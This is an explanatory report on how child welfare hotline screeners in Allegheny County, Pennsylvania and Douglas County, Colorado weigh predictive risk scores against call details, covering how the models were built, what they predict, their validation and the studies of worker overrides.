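# How child welfare hotline screeners reason with predictive risk scores

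## How a hotline report becomes a decision, and where the score enters

In child welfare hotline screening, a public agency decides whether to investigate a report of suspected child abuse or neglect or to close it without a visit. Agencies in the United States make this decision on about four million calls a year, which concern a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a screening algorithm. In a few places, the workers who decide also see the output of a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses records public agencies already hold on a family to estimate how likely some future event is. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first such model in child welfare in August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, or AFST, gives each report (the county calls it a referral) a score from 1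 to 20. A high score means that a child in the home is comparatively likely to end up in foster care. Douglas County, Colorado, later introduced a similar score, the Douglas County Decision Aide, or DCDA. In both counties, people make the decision, and the score is one of several pieces of information they see.

### One referral in Allegheny County

In an invented example, a school counsellor reports that a seven-year-old boy has come to class hungry and unwashed for two weeks and says his mother sleeps all day. State staff classify the report as possible neglect and pass it to the county. A county screener checks the details with the counsellor, learns that a two-year-old sister and the mother's boyfriend also live in the home, and adds both to the referral. She then searches the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many agencies. She finds drug treatment for the mother, a jail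 booking for the boyfriend, and two earlier referrals that the county closed without a visit. She then clicks a button to run the AFST, which gives the referral a score of 16.

The counsellor has also mentioned that a grandmother now collects the boy after school and feeds him. The screener thinks this is enough and recommends screening the referral out, which means closing it. Her supervisor reads the same file, worries about a toddler whom no teacher sees, and screens the referral in, so an investigator will visit.

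If the supervisor opens an investigation when the grandmother has the situation under control, a county worker still comes to the door, questions the boy's teachers and relatives, and may collect medical records. The inquiry can last up to 60 days, and for some families it ends with a judge ordering a child out of the home. If the supervisor wrongly closes the referral instead, the toddler stays where she is, and no official checks on her until somebody calls again.

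Most of this sequence comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the AFST, which matters more for the paper's findings than for its account of office procedure. The screener takes in the referral, reviews the records, runs the tool and makes a recommendation to the supervisor, who decides. For certain combinations of score and age, the software sets a default decision, which the supervisor can override. Investigators and the caseworkers who may take over later never see the score. They also work in regional offices, away from the central screening unit, so they have little chance to hear about it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in a 2024 research brief that, because neither group sees the score, it does not affect what an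 investigator concludes about the family or a later decision to remove a child.

Pennsylvania law limits which referrals the score can affect. State staff sort each report into one of two categories. Child protective services referrals allege abuse as the state statute defines it, and the county must investigate all of them. General protective services referrals mostly allege neglect, and the county may screen them out. The software computes a score for both, but the county uses it only for general protective services referrals, because it must investigate the others regardless.

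Protective (abuse) referrals and general ones tend to involve different allegations. In the referrals from 2010 to 2019 that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed, 64 percent of the protective referrals alleged physical maltreatment. The most common allegations in the general referrals were inadequate physical care, at 29 percent, and a caregiver's substance abuse, at 22 percent. The score therefore informs decisions about poor care and parental drug use far more often than decisions about physical injuries. Screeners and supervisors sent 44 percent of the general referrals to an investigator, which leaves a lot of room for judgment.

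Screeners also have many referrals to process. In 2017 Allegheny County received 15,768 referrals, 11,751 of them in the general category, and had 34 screeners and supervisors to process them, at 30 to 60 minutes for a typical referral, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). In April 2017, about one referral in ten produced no score because the county had only basic details, such as age, gender and address, on everyone named in it. Staff assessed those referrals as they had before the tool was introduced.

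The screener has already searched the records before using the score, but those records run to hundreds of separate items. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the tool's first months, says the score was intended to help with calls that leave the risk unclear. A caller may know very little. The counsellor in the example sees how the boy looks at nine in the morning but doesn't know that the boyfriend has been in jail.

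### The team meeting in Douglas County

In Colorado, a group makes the decision instead of a screener and a supervisor. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines Douglas County's RED ("read, evaluate and direct") teams. Caseworkers on each team meet to review incoming referrals one at a time, and either screen each one out or assign it to a caseworker for investigation. Each meeting covered one to ten referrals, about five on average. For a trial of the new tool, the county randomly chose which teams could open the score during their meeting.

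An Allegheny screener sees the score at her own desk, after going through the call and the records and before writing a recommendation that someone else will review. In Douglas County, colleagues see the score while discussing the referral together, and anyone in the room can comment on it. This is why researchers could record how workers interpreted the score as they worked.

The two screens also differ. Where no default rule applies, the Allegheny screener sees a number on a bar that runs from green to red. The Douglas County team saw the number on a dial, beside a chart showing the predicted percentage of children at each score who would enter out-of-home care within two years. The team could use the chart to find the probability that a score of 14 represented, which isn't clear from the number alone.

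### How researchers built the score

The same research centre at Auckland University of Technology worked on both tools. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail the method for Allegheny's second version, which the county introduced at the end of 2018.

The model's developers began with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014. Each record represented one child on one referral, so some of the 46,507 children appeared more than once. The developers tracked what happened to each child until July 2016. They then kept only the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the child in, because the model was meant to estimate how likely a removal is if an investigation takes place. To each record they added 451 variables about the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and the referral, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile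 probation, behavioural health and birth records. They fitted the model on 70 percent of the records and checked it on the rest.

The model was fitted with lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the weights and so sets the weights of variables that add little to zero. This left 126 of the 451 variables. For each new referral, the model multiplies these variables by their weights, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that a court will place the child outside the home within two years.

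The screener sees a score instead of that probability. The researchers ranked the child records by probability and divided them into twenty equal groups, so each score covers five percent of the records. A 20 means that the child is in the top five percent, not that removal is nearly certain. Eiermann and colleagues report that on the similar scale in Douglas County, a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal.

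The model scores every child in the household, including those the caller made no allegation about, and the software displays only the highest score. In the invented case, the boy might have scored 9 and his sister 16, and the screener would see only the 16. A family with more children is therefore more likely to show a high score, and the average general referral names more than two children. The county's figures probably reflect this effect. The scale is set so that scores of 18 and above cover 15 percent of child records, yet 24 percent of referrals fell under the default rule for high scores, which requires both a score of at least 18 and a child aged 16 or younger.

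The first version, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, relied on ordinary logistic regression, which also turns a weighted sum into a probability but has no penalty to reduce the number of variables. One of its two models predicted removal after an investigation, and the other predicted that someone would report the child again after the county had screened the referral out. The screener saw whichever score was higher. The researchers dropped the second model because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling. Repeat calls were also only loosely tied to serious harm, the model over-represented Black children, and screeners did not find that its high scores identified cases worth investigating.

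The new version also dropped public benefit records, such as food assistance. Vaithianathan and colleagues give a technical reason for this rather than an ethical one about poverty: the records had changed over time and no longer matched the data behind the first version. The new version added allegation categories. The first version had ignored what the caller said had happened, even though screeners had long relied on that information, and the researchers suspected that the omission had made screeners trust the tool less.

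The second version, a lasso model, predicted removal better than the first. Predictive accuracy here is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened scores higher than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than a coin toss. The researchers first reported 77 to 78 percent for the original model. That was too high because siblings could be split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to check it, so the model was partly tested on families it had been fitted to. Allegheny County later gave the corrected figure for removal as 70 percent. The lasso model reached 76 percent, a real gain, though it still ranked many pairs in the wrong order. A third version followed in July 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still called it the most recent one in 2026.

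### Why the county wanted a score

Before 2016, Allegheny County used no formal assessment tool at its hotline. It expected screeners to review the linked records, but gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and couldn't check whether they had done the review. Screeners also didn't learn what later happened to the families, so they had little chance to correct their own habits. The county's Department of Human Services lists three aims for its risk-scoring tool: to miss fewer children at risk of maltreatment, to spare families investigations that are unlikely to find maltreatment, and to make screeners more consistent with one another in how they use the data.

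To support the first two aims, the county cites its researchers' findings about past decisions. Staff had screened out one in four children in the highest-risk group and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases. The county repeated both figures in its 2024 brief to describe how screeners had performed without the tool.

But the model sorted the cases into "highest-risk" and "lowest-risk". The researchers counted how often staff decisions had differed from scores that did not yet exist. That count doesn't show whether the decisions were mistakes, but outcomes from Allegheny County offer some evidence. Among the highest-risk children, half of those the county screened in entered foster care within two years, and nine in ten of those it screened out were referred again. Of the lowest-risk referrals that the county investigated, one percent led to a placement.

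The low-risk figure seems to me the more persuasive of the two... 

An investigation can help a family without ending in a removal, for instance by connecting them with services, but a one percent placement rate suggests that many of those investigations were unnecessary. The high-risk figure is weaker evidence. The foster care rate covers only children whom staff chose to investigate, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found among those they turned away. For those children the county has only new referrals, an outcome its own researchers later dropped as a poor sign of serious harm. The first version of the model also did not use the allegation. A screener who closed a referral because the caller described nothing dangerous was using information the model lacked, but her decision is still counted as missing a high-risk child.

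### Where hotlines use such scores in late 2026

Allegheny County still uses its tool. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the tool in the present tense as support for screeners and supervisors. It says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, which is a broader term than removal, the outcome the model predicts.

In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado as users of similar decision aids. The list isn't limited to hotline screening, and a county can use such an aid later, for example in supervising open investigations. Larimer and Douglas have both tried theirs in hotline screening. Most agencies still rely on questionnaires that workers fill in by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*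 (2026), an issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds state child welfare programmes. The brief argues for replacing the questionnaires with predictive models and lists hotline screening first among the models' uses.

Federal money followed within months. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), published on 28 May, the Administration for Children and Families said it wanted to expand uses that counties had tested to whole states. The agency's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offers ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, over three years, to state, territorial and tribal agencies. The uses it highlights include making decisions at hotline intake more consistent and accurate. Applicants must also explain how they will keep checking the model and its risk thresholds,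 and how much discretion workers will have to override it.

OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a federal notice of 13 August, lists the winners as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported that only some of them plan to use a model to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. It gave 30 September 2026 as the expected start and noted that only a handful of child welfare agencies had adopted such models.

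## What the score predicts and what the screener has to decide

The screener who takes the counsellor's call about the hungry seven-year-old has to judge from the counsellor's account whether the boy or his sister is in danger now. The AFST and the DCDA forecast whether a child will be removed from home within two years. *Douglas County Decision Aide*, by the Colorado tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, describes the score as help in deciding whether to investigate, but removal comes much later in a case than that decision.

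The two questions can have different answers. A child may be in serious danger tonight in a family that no agency has ever dealt with. Another child, whose parents have long records of jail and drug treatment, may be safe this week and still quite likely to enter care next year.

Few removals happen soon after the call. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States whose screening teams use a similar score. Among child records that reached those teams, about 2 percent show a removal within 720 days and about 0.2 percent show one within the first 75 days.

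### Reading a score of 20

In Douglas County, children who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal, so about 65 of every 100 children with that score would not enter care. Eiermann and colleagues put the chance at less than 5 percent for children who scored below 9.

Because the score is only a ranking, the difference in risk between neighbouring scores varies. The chance of entering care differs by no more than five percentage points across scores 1 to 8, but rises by at least thirty between 8 and 20. A child at 20 is at least seven times as likely to enter care as a child at 8, although 20 is only two and a half times 8. So a 20 isn't necessarily twice as risky as a 10, and comparing them requires the percentages behind the two scores.

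A score of 20 also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. In the test data for the second version of Allegheny County's model, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that around 55 percent of child records with a score of 20 were followed by a placement within two years. That figure covers only children whom the county had investigated.

Allegheny's default rule for high scores shows the same uncertainty. In the test data, a little under half of the referrals that met the rule led to the placement of at least one child. The rule also missed nearly half of all referrals that led to a placement.

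### What Allegheny's workers made of a two-year forecast

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny County's hotline. Both groups said they based their decisions on evidence of immediate danger to the child.

Some screeners rejected the two-year forecast as a basis for screening because they did not see assessing long-range risk as their job. One screener said that the risk of removal within two years was at times "not feeling like it's super relevant to the decision that is needed."

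Other workers thought a longer view could add to their own, but they did not know how to weigh it. For example, a call might describe nothing dangerous while the score is 17. The screener then has to decide whether the score justifies a visit, and whether it should count for more than a grandmother who feeds the boy every afternoon. Nobody had given these workers a method for combining the score with what they learned from the call, and the score came without reasons that they could weigh against those facts. One supervisor also worried that screeners would read "risk" on the screen as immediate danger.

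Some of the people who objected knew exactly what the score predicts, so the disagreement isn't simply a misunderstanding. But these were thirteen people in one office, so we can't tell how common each view is among hotline workers.

### When removal measures danger, and when it measures the agency

One screener raised a more basic objection, telling Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement raises the risk of removal "because we're the only ones that can remove the children." The same screener had heard the county describe the tool as a way to find families who slip through the cracks, but the families it repeatedly flagged were ones the agency already knew well.

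The objection is partly true by definition. A child rarely enters foster care unless the agency has investigated, so a model fitted to all referrals would partly learn which families screeners tend to investigate. Allegheny's developers avoided this by fitting the model only to screened-in children. Because all of those children had been investigated, the decision to investigate can't explain why some entered care and others didn't. Oregon's child welfare agency defined its prediction similarly. Its tool estimates whether a report will lead to removal if the agency assigns it for investigation (Oregon DHS, *Safety at Screening Tool*, 2019).

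A child's removal can reflect the decisions of investigators and judges as well as the danger in the home. Removal is a fair measure of danger if officials are equally likely to remove children from equally dangerous homes. But if they more readily remove a toddler whose mother has an old case file, the model will treat an old case file as a sign of risk, and the score will reflect the officials' habit as well as the danger. The second version of Allegheny's model uses such records, including counts of past referrals, cases the agency opened and the child's earlier placements. A history like that may reflect years of real danger or an agency that watches some families more closely than others, and removal data alone isn't enough to tell which.

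The score did not influence the removals used to fit the second version, because the developers stopped tracking the children just before the county began using the tool. A model fitted to later years could include removals that the score had influenced, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation makes removal possible.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) describes a further problem that arises whenever a decision changes the outcome a model predicts. Let X be what the agency knows about a family, and let Y equal 1 if the bad outcome happens. Each family has two possible outcomes, Y¹ if the agency investigates and Y⁰ if it doesn't, and nobody observes both. An ordinary model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the bad outcome given whatever staff did with similar families in the past. A screener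 considering whether to close a referral needs P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), the chance of the bad outcome if nobody investigates.

The two probabilities differ most for families that an investigation helps. Suppose there are 100 similar families, and in 40 of them a child would come to harm if the agency did nothing. The agency investigates all 100 and arranges treatment, and harm occurs in only 10. An ordinary model trained on these outcomes predicts a risk of 10 percent. A later screener sees a low score, closes a referral on a similar family, and leaves the child with a risk of 40 percent.

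Coston and colleagues estimate the missing quantity from families the agency did not investigate. This works only if the recorded information includes everything that affected both the screener's decision and the later outcome. They consider this assumption reasonable for child welfare but note that nobody can test it. The assumption seems demanding to me at a hotline, where a screener may close a referral because of a remark that is never entered in a data field.

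The approach has another difficulty with removal, because closing a referral all but rules out removal until somebody calls again. A low removal rate among uninvestigated children would therefore be weak evidence that they were safe. As a result, the Allegheny score gives a screener some information about what may happen if she sends an investigator, but no direct information about what may happen if she doesn't.

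### Why the developers stopped predicting repeat calls

The repeat-call model in the first version of the AFST did address what happens after a referral is closed. The screener's objection doesn't apply to this outcome, because the agency doesn't make the repeat calls. Neighbours, teachers and feuding relatives make them, and the developers dropped the outcome partly because it depended on these people's behaviour.

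Vaithianathan and colleagues also compared the scores with children's hospital visits for injuries. The repeat-call model added nothing to what the removal model already showed. They traced its over-representation of Black children to the first report to the hotline, the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

Combining the removal and repeat-call models had made the displayed score hard to interpret. In the developers' example, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat call, while a younger sibling scores 7 and 11. The screener sees only the 15 and can't tell that it is for a repeat call. Dropping the repeat-call model gave the score a single meaning, but it also left the county without any estimate of what happens to children it decides not to visit.

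### The designers' reply

The designers chose the two-year horizon because screeners already attend to immediate danger, and a second estimate of it would mostly repeat their own judgment. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that before the tool, screeners had to make quick decisions from a mass of records and often relied heavily on the allegation. The designers intended a long-range forecast from those records to supply what screeners tended to leave out.

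The invented referral shows why this argument is appealing. The counsellor has described two bad weeks, but the mother's treatment, the boyfriend's jail booking and the two earlier referrals cover a longer period. Each of these might not look alarming on its own. A screener who judges each call by its own allegation could close a third referral, then a fourth, without weighing the pattern.

In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues quote, a deputy director of the county's Department of Human Services similarly said screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation, not the child's future risk." The deputy director also said that getting them to trust the score was a process. But distrust explains only part of the resistance. A worker can believe the forecast is accurate and still think future risk is the wrong question. Even workers who welcome the score need to know how much weight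 to give it.

Haim and Vaithianathan argue that forecasting removal, which the screener objects to, is an advantage. A screening team in their county has no more than about 15 minutes on average for each referral, while the decision to remove a child comes later, with more facts and a fuller legal process. A forecast of removal therefore gives the hotline some of that better-informed judgment earlier. This is a good answer to the worry that removals are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the worry about shared habits, because more time does not help if investigators and judges give too much weight to the same past records.

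A randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* offers some support for combining a long-range score with workers' own judgment. Child injury admissions to hospital fell by 21 percent when workers had access to the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that they shifted their attention to information that complemented it. However, the trial tested workers and the score together, so the fall in injuries does not show how much of the score itself reflects danger.

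### Injuries recorded outside the agency

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged the concern that a model fitted to placements might predict the system's response instead of harm to children. To test this, researchers need a measure of harm that does not come from the agency, so they linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use.

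They then used odds ratios to compare children on referrals that met the high-risk rule with all other referred children. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds. The comparison counted only hospital visits after the referral, so it excluded earlier injuries that might have prompted the call.

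| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (comparison) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The contrast is sharper at the ends of the scale. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) compared the top 5 percent of children by risk score with the bottom half. For injuries of any cause, the rates were 14.5 per 100 children in the top group and 4.9 in the bottom half. For abuse-related injuries, they were 2.0 and 0.2. The second difference is tenfold, but about 98 of every 100 children in the top group still had no hospital visit for an abuse-related injury.

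The developers of the second version also looked at deaths and near-deaths more than 50 days after a referral. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 0.07 more cases per 1,000, so a ten-point difference would correspond to less than one additional case per 1,000.

These results count against the strongest version of the screener's objection, that the score reflects only the agency's behaviour. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why high-scoring children go to hospital with injuries more often.

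The cancer row is less reassuring. The developers used cancer as a placebo test because maltreatment doesn't cause it, so a link with the score would suggest that the score also picks up something else, perhaps which families use the hospital. They saw no strong link and concluded that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries. For non-Black children, though, the cancer ratio is statistically significant and slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injuries. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 1.16 to 2.43, so chance may explain the result, but the developers' conclusion is still stronger than the evidence supports.

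The weaker ratios for Black children also have more than one possible explanation. In their summary of the hospital study, the designers say the score is particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, and that the system may be under-protecting them. A similar gap could appear if officials removed Black children at lower levels of danger than White children.

Hospital records also leave out much of what hotline screeners deal with. The score mostly informs decisions about neglect, and a hungry or unsupervised child may never need a hospital. Injuries are good evidence that the score tracks some serious harm, but much weaker evidence about ordinary neglect referrals.

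### The legal standard and the missing allegation

State statutes differ in detail, but Haim and Vaithianathan describe the usual basis for intervention as conduct that harms a child or creates a substantial risk of imminent harm. The score in their county uses nothing from the current referral, so a family would get the same score whether the caller described a bruised infant or an untidy kitchen. They conclude that the score's predictions do not fully correspond to the legal standard for screening, and that the score without the allegation gives the agency no legal ground to act.

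A family's history is still legally relevant, because an agency has to consider whether harmful behaviour is likely to recur and whether its own involvement would help. Haim and Vaithianathan also suggest that a score trained to predict removals may implicitly reflect some of the fuller legal test behind those decisions. It can do so only on average, because the model's data don't include the facts that would decide the case in front of the team.

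Their criticism applies less to Allegheny's second version, which includes the category of the current allegation. But the counsellor's account would enter the model only as something like "neglect", without any mention of the grandmother who now feeds the boy. Haim and Vaithianathan think workers' discretion and discussion are most useful in cases like this, where the new call changes what the records suggest.

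## What screeners trust more than the score

In Allegheny County, the screener is the first person who can notice when a call changes how to interpret a family's records. Kawakami and colleagues watched screeners do this at the county's hotline office, in what the researchers describe as the first in-depth qualitative study of how workers use the AFST.

The researchers visited twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing the nine screeners and four supervisors. They used contextual inquiry, in which an observer sits beside workers, watches them work and asks them to explain what they are doing. Workers thought aloud as they went through a referral, and the observers held their questions while a screener was on the phone. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation made with the score. They also watched two supervisors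 make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. Interviews with all thirteen workers averaged about 47 minutes.

The researchers came from outside the county government and wrote up their findings independently. But they saw only 21 scored decisions, all in one office. The sample is large enough to show what kinds of facts workers weigh against a score, but too small to show how often each kind outweighs it. The visits took place about five years after the tool's launch, under the default rules of that time.

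### The allegation and the caller

Workers told the researchers that they go against the score mainly because of the details of the allegation and the social situation behind it. One supervisor said the decision on a high score depended on "what's being reported and what the allegations are," and on whether younger children in the house might be unsafe. Truancy was an easy case for this supervisor. A 15-year-old who has had contact with several public programmes can get a high score when the caller reports only missed school, which the supervisor did not think put a teenager at high risk.

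The AFST uses the category of the allegation, such as neglect, caregiver substance abuse or parent-child conflict, but not its details. Workers took a caregiver's substance abuse as a strong sign of immediate danger. Parent-child conflict meant much less to them until they knew what had happened, partly because people from different cultures see such conflicts differently.

In Douglas County the score is further removed from the call, because the DCDA uses nothing from the current report. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of the county's team meetings and found that caseworkers drew on details the score left out. Caseworkers gave little weight to a parent's drink-driving charge or recent drinking unless it threatened the child. One said it would be different if a girl reported her parents driving her while drunk. The team screened out a neglect referral with a score of 19 after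 a caseworker pointed out that nothing suggested the boy was malnourished, that he had soap to wash with, and that he had eventually made it home from school.

Some of these details are better evidence about the present than about the future. In one Douglas County case, the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team supposed that the score was too high because the model couldn't account for the change. Two weeks of sobriety matters in judging whether the child is safe tonight, but it is weak evidence about the next two years, which is the period the score covers.

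Workers in both counties also judged the caller. In Allegheny, they considered the caller's relationship to the child and the accused adult, the caller's cultural background, and what the caller might gain. Douglas County caseworkers trusted health workers and police officers, but repeatedly doubted young children and divorcing adults. Doubting young children can be dangerous because a child may be the only witness to what happens at home.

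The caller's motive mattered most in custody disputes. During the visits, a few Allegheny screeners handled referrals that they believed had high scores mainly because people had reported the family several times. The model uses the number of past referrals, and a higher number raises the score. From their phone conversations, the screeners concluded that some calls were "retaliation reports" from parents who repeatedly reported each other, and that others came from callers who had misunderstood a family from another culture. Kawakami and colleagues don't say how each of these referrals ended, but they report that workers often overrode high scores that seemed to come from repeated reports.

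### Who is with the child

The AFST doesn't account for a parent's or alleged perpetrator's relationship with the child. If a father is named on the referral, his records can affect the score whether he cares for the child every day or left twelve years ago. One screener said that workers sometimes, but not always, know which is true.

One screener recalled a referral that had a high score, apparently because someone had wrongly included the child's father among the people whose records went into the model. The screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Since nothing else pointed to immediate danger, the workers overrode the score.

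Another remembered case went the opposite way. The score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information that this relative was in contact with the family. The workers screened the referral in because of what the caller said.

A Douglas County team made a similar argument. The caseworkers thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. The child was instead living part of the time with a new step-parent. This information was relevant, but it only partly supported a lower estimate, because the team also had to assess the step-parent.

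### How old the record is, and who is already helping

Kawakami and colleagues watched one screener find that a parent had a criminal history, then ten years with no further offences. Other information suggested that the parent had "started a new life." The screener judged the old record irrelevant to the child's risk. The study doesn't report the final decision on that referral.

Douglas County caseworkers reasoned the same way when they screened out another referral with a score of 19. They said that the earlier reports and the concerns about a parent's substance use were "from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them.

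Recent events could also make workers more worried than the score suggested. Caseworkers in Douglas County thought a model built on history would miss a divorce, or a parent's decision to stop medication or counselling. In one referral, the only history they could see was one drink-driving charge, so they expected a low score. But they were worried about a recent divorce that, according to the report, might have led to drinking and drug problems.

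Caseworkers also considered what help a family already had. They justified four decisions to screen out by noting that the family was already in contact with social workers or that someone had referred a parent to a substance abuse counsellor. Colorado's rules let caseworkers deal with new concerns inside an open assessment, so they could sometimes still look into a concern after closing the new referral. Unlike their other reasons, this one can apply even if the family's risk is as high as the score suggests. They were arguing that a second investigation would add little, and a forecast of removal doesn't show whether that is true. A referral to a counsellor is less reassuring than an open assessment, though, because the parent may never go.

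### Two agencies with team decisions

*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023), presented at the Society for Social Work and Research conference, also found a preference for the referral over the score. The researchers studied two county agencies that use algorithmic tools in screening. They reviewed 21 practice documents, made seven observations of workers using the tool, and interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders. They then checked their initial findings in 11 focus groups with 39 people, including some who had developed or evaluated the tools.

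In these agencies, a supervisor opened the score during a team meeting. The team compared it with their long discussion of the referral and the family's history, and reached a decision that might or might not match it. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool for the extra information and accountability it provided. But practitioners said its output did not fit the content of referrals or the legal requirements for screening. Haim and Vaithianathan describe the same mismatch from a legal perspective.

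The full version, *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024), adds that people's views of the tool depended partly on their role, policy, how the agency had introduced the tool and how staff communicated. The evidence is mainly what workers say they do, since the researchers observed the tool in use only seven times. The conference abstract doesn't name the two counties, so other researchers may have studied one or both of them too.

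### A story about one family and an average over many

In all these cases, workers ask why the records look the way they do and whether the cause could hurt this child. Kawakami and colleagues call the result a causal narrative. With the hungry seven-year-old, the screener would want to know what the boyfriend's jail booking was for, whether he is ever alone with the children, and whether the mother has just started drug treatment or just dropped out. The answer to one question can change what the other facts mean. If the mother started treatment last month, her sleeping all day may be a side effect, and the two earlier referrals may describe a problem she is now dealing with.

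The model gives each variable one fixed weight, so one more past referral adds the same amount to the score for a child with feuding parents as for a child whose teacher keeps noticing bruises.

Suppose 100 families have identical records, including six earlier reports each. In 60 of these families, the reports come from parents fighting over custody, and 3 of the 60 later lose a child to foster care. In the other 40, the reports describe real trouble, and 12 of the 40 lose a child. Because the records are identical, the model gives all 100 families the same risk, 15 percent. A screener who can tell the two groups apart would correctly put the risk at 5 percent for the first group and 30 percent for the second.

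The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of a removal given the records X, averaged over all the contexts in which those records occur. The screener has also learned some of the context, C, so she is trying to judge P(Y = 1 | X, C).

Her advantage depends on sorting the families correctly. Suppose she mistakes 20 of the 40 troubled families for feuding ones, and 6 of those 20 later have a child removed. Her "feuding" group now contains 80 families and 9 removals, a risk of about 11 percent, which is not much below the model's 15 percent. If she closes all 80 referrals, she turns away 9 of the 15 families that later have a child removed.

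The weight the model gives to past referrals already reflects some custody disputes. If feuding families were in the data and their repeated reports did not lead to removal, they lowered that weight. A screener who discounts repeated reports because such reports are often spiteful may therefore be correcting for spite a second time. She improves on the weight when she knows something about the specific reports in front of her. The weight's own correction is probably incomplete, though, because the model's data came only from investigated referrals and left out disputes that staff recognised and closed.

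### When the preference is justified

The visiting relative is the clearest case for going against a score. The information about the relative was new and specific to this child, and the model could not use it. A screener who followed the low score would have ignored the most important thing the caller told her.

The case of the jailed father is less clear. If he did not belong on the referral, leaving his records out corrected a mistake. But the tool does not show what raised a score, so the screener was guessing that his records had. A father's jail record can also help predict removal even if he never touches the child, for instance if the mother is short of money and has nobody to help her. A man who is in jail this week may also be home within two years. The workers had good reason to think he was no danger at the time of the call, but less reason to think the forecast was wrong.

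Old criminal records raise a different problem, because the screener may be discounting something that barely affects the score. The criminal-history variables that Kawakami and colleagues mention as raising the score concern the child's own juvenile probation, now or in the past year. The model may have given a parent's ten-year-old offence little or no weight. If so, the screener was right to set the offence aside, but the offence gave her no reason to distrust a high score.

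In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, state law sets conditions for sending a referral to a screening team. These include at least two reports screened out in the last 12 months, at least three assigned for investigation in that time, and a relevant criminal history for an adult in the home. Their summary of the law gives no time limit for convictions for child abuse or violence. The law is consistent with the screeners' views that recent reports deserve more attention and that it matters who lives with the child. It gives less support to the view that a violent offence is irrelevant after ten years without further incident. These conditions determine only whether a team reviews the referral, so they don't settle how much weight the team should give an old offence.

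The county's own experience partly supports the screeners on custody disputes. It stopped predicting repeat calls partly because, as it noted in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a high score could mean something other than serious maltreatment. Past calls may still help predict removal, and the later model gives them a positive weight. An allegation can also be true whatever the caller's motive. A father who wants custody may exaggerate, but he may also be the person who sees the child's bruises every second weekend. None of these studies tested whether reports made during custody disputes predict harm less well than other reports.

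Knowledge from outside the model can also mislead. Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on a British government blog, gives an invented example. A worker called Molly hears from a neighbour about shouting, slamming doors and children crying for three days. The tool rates the risk as low, but that morning Molly heard about a child who died after workers had dismissed similar reports, so she sends someone to visit. Like the workers in the case of the visiting relative, she goes against a low score because of information the tool didn't have, but her information is about another family. The post calls this "biased artificing," in contrast to "expert artificing," in which a worker spots something too rare for a statistical tool to detect.

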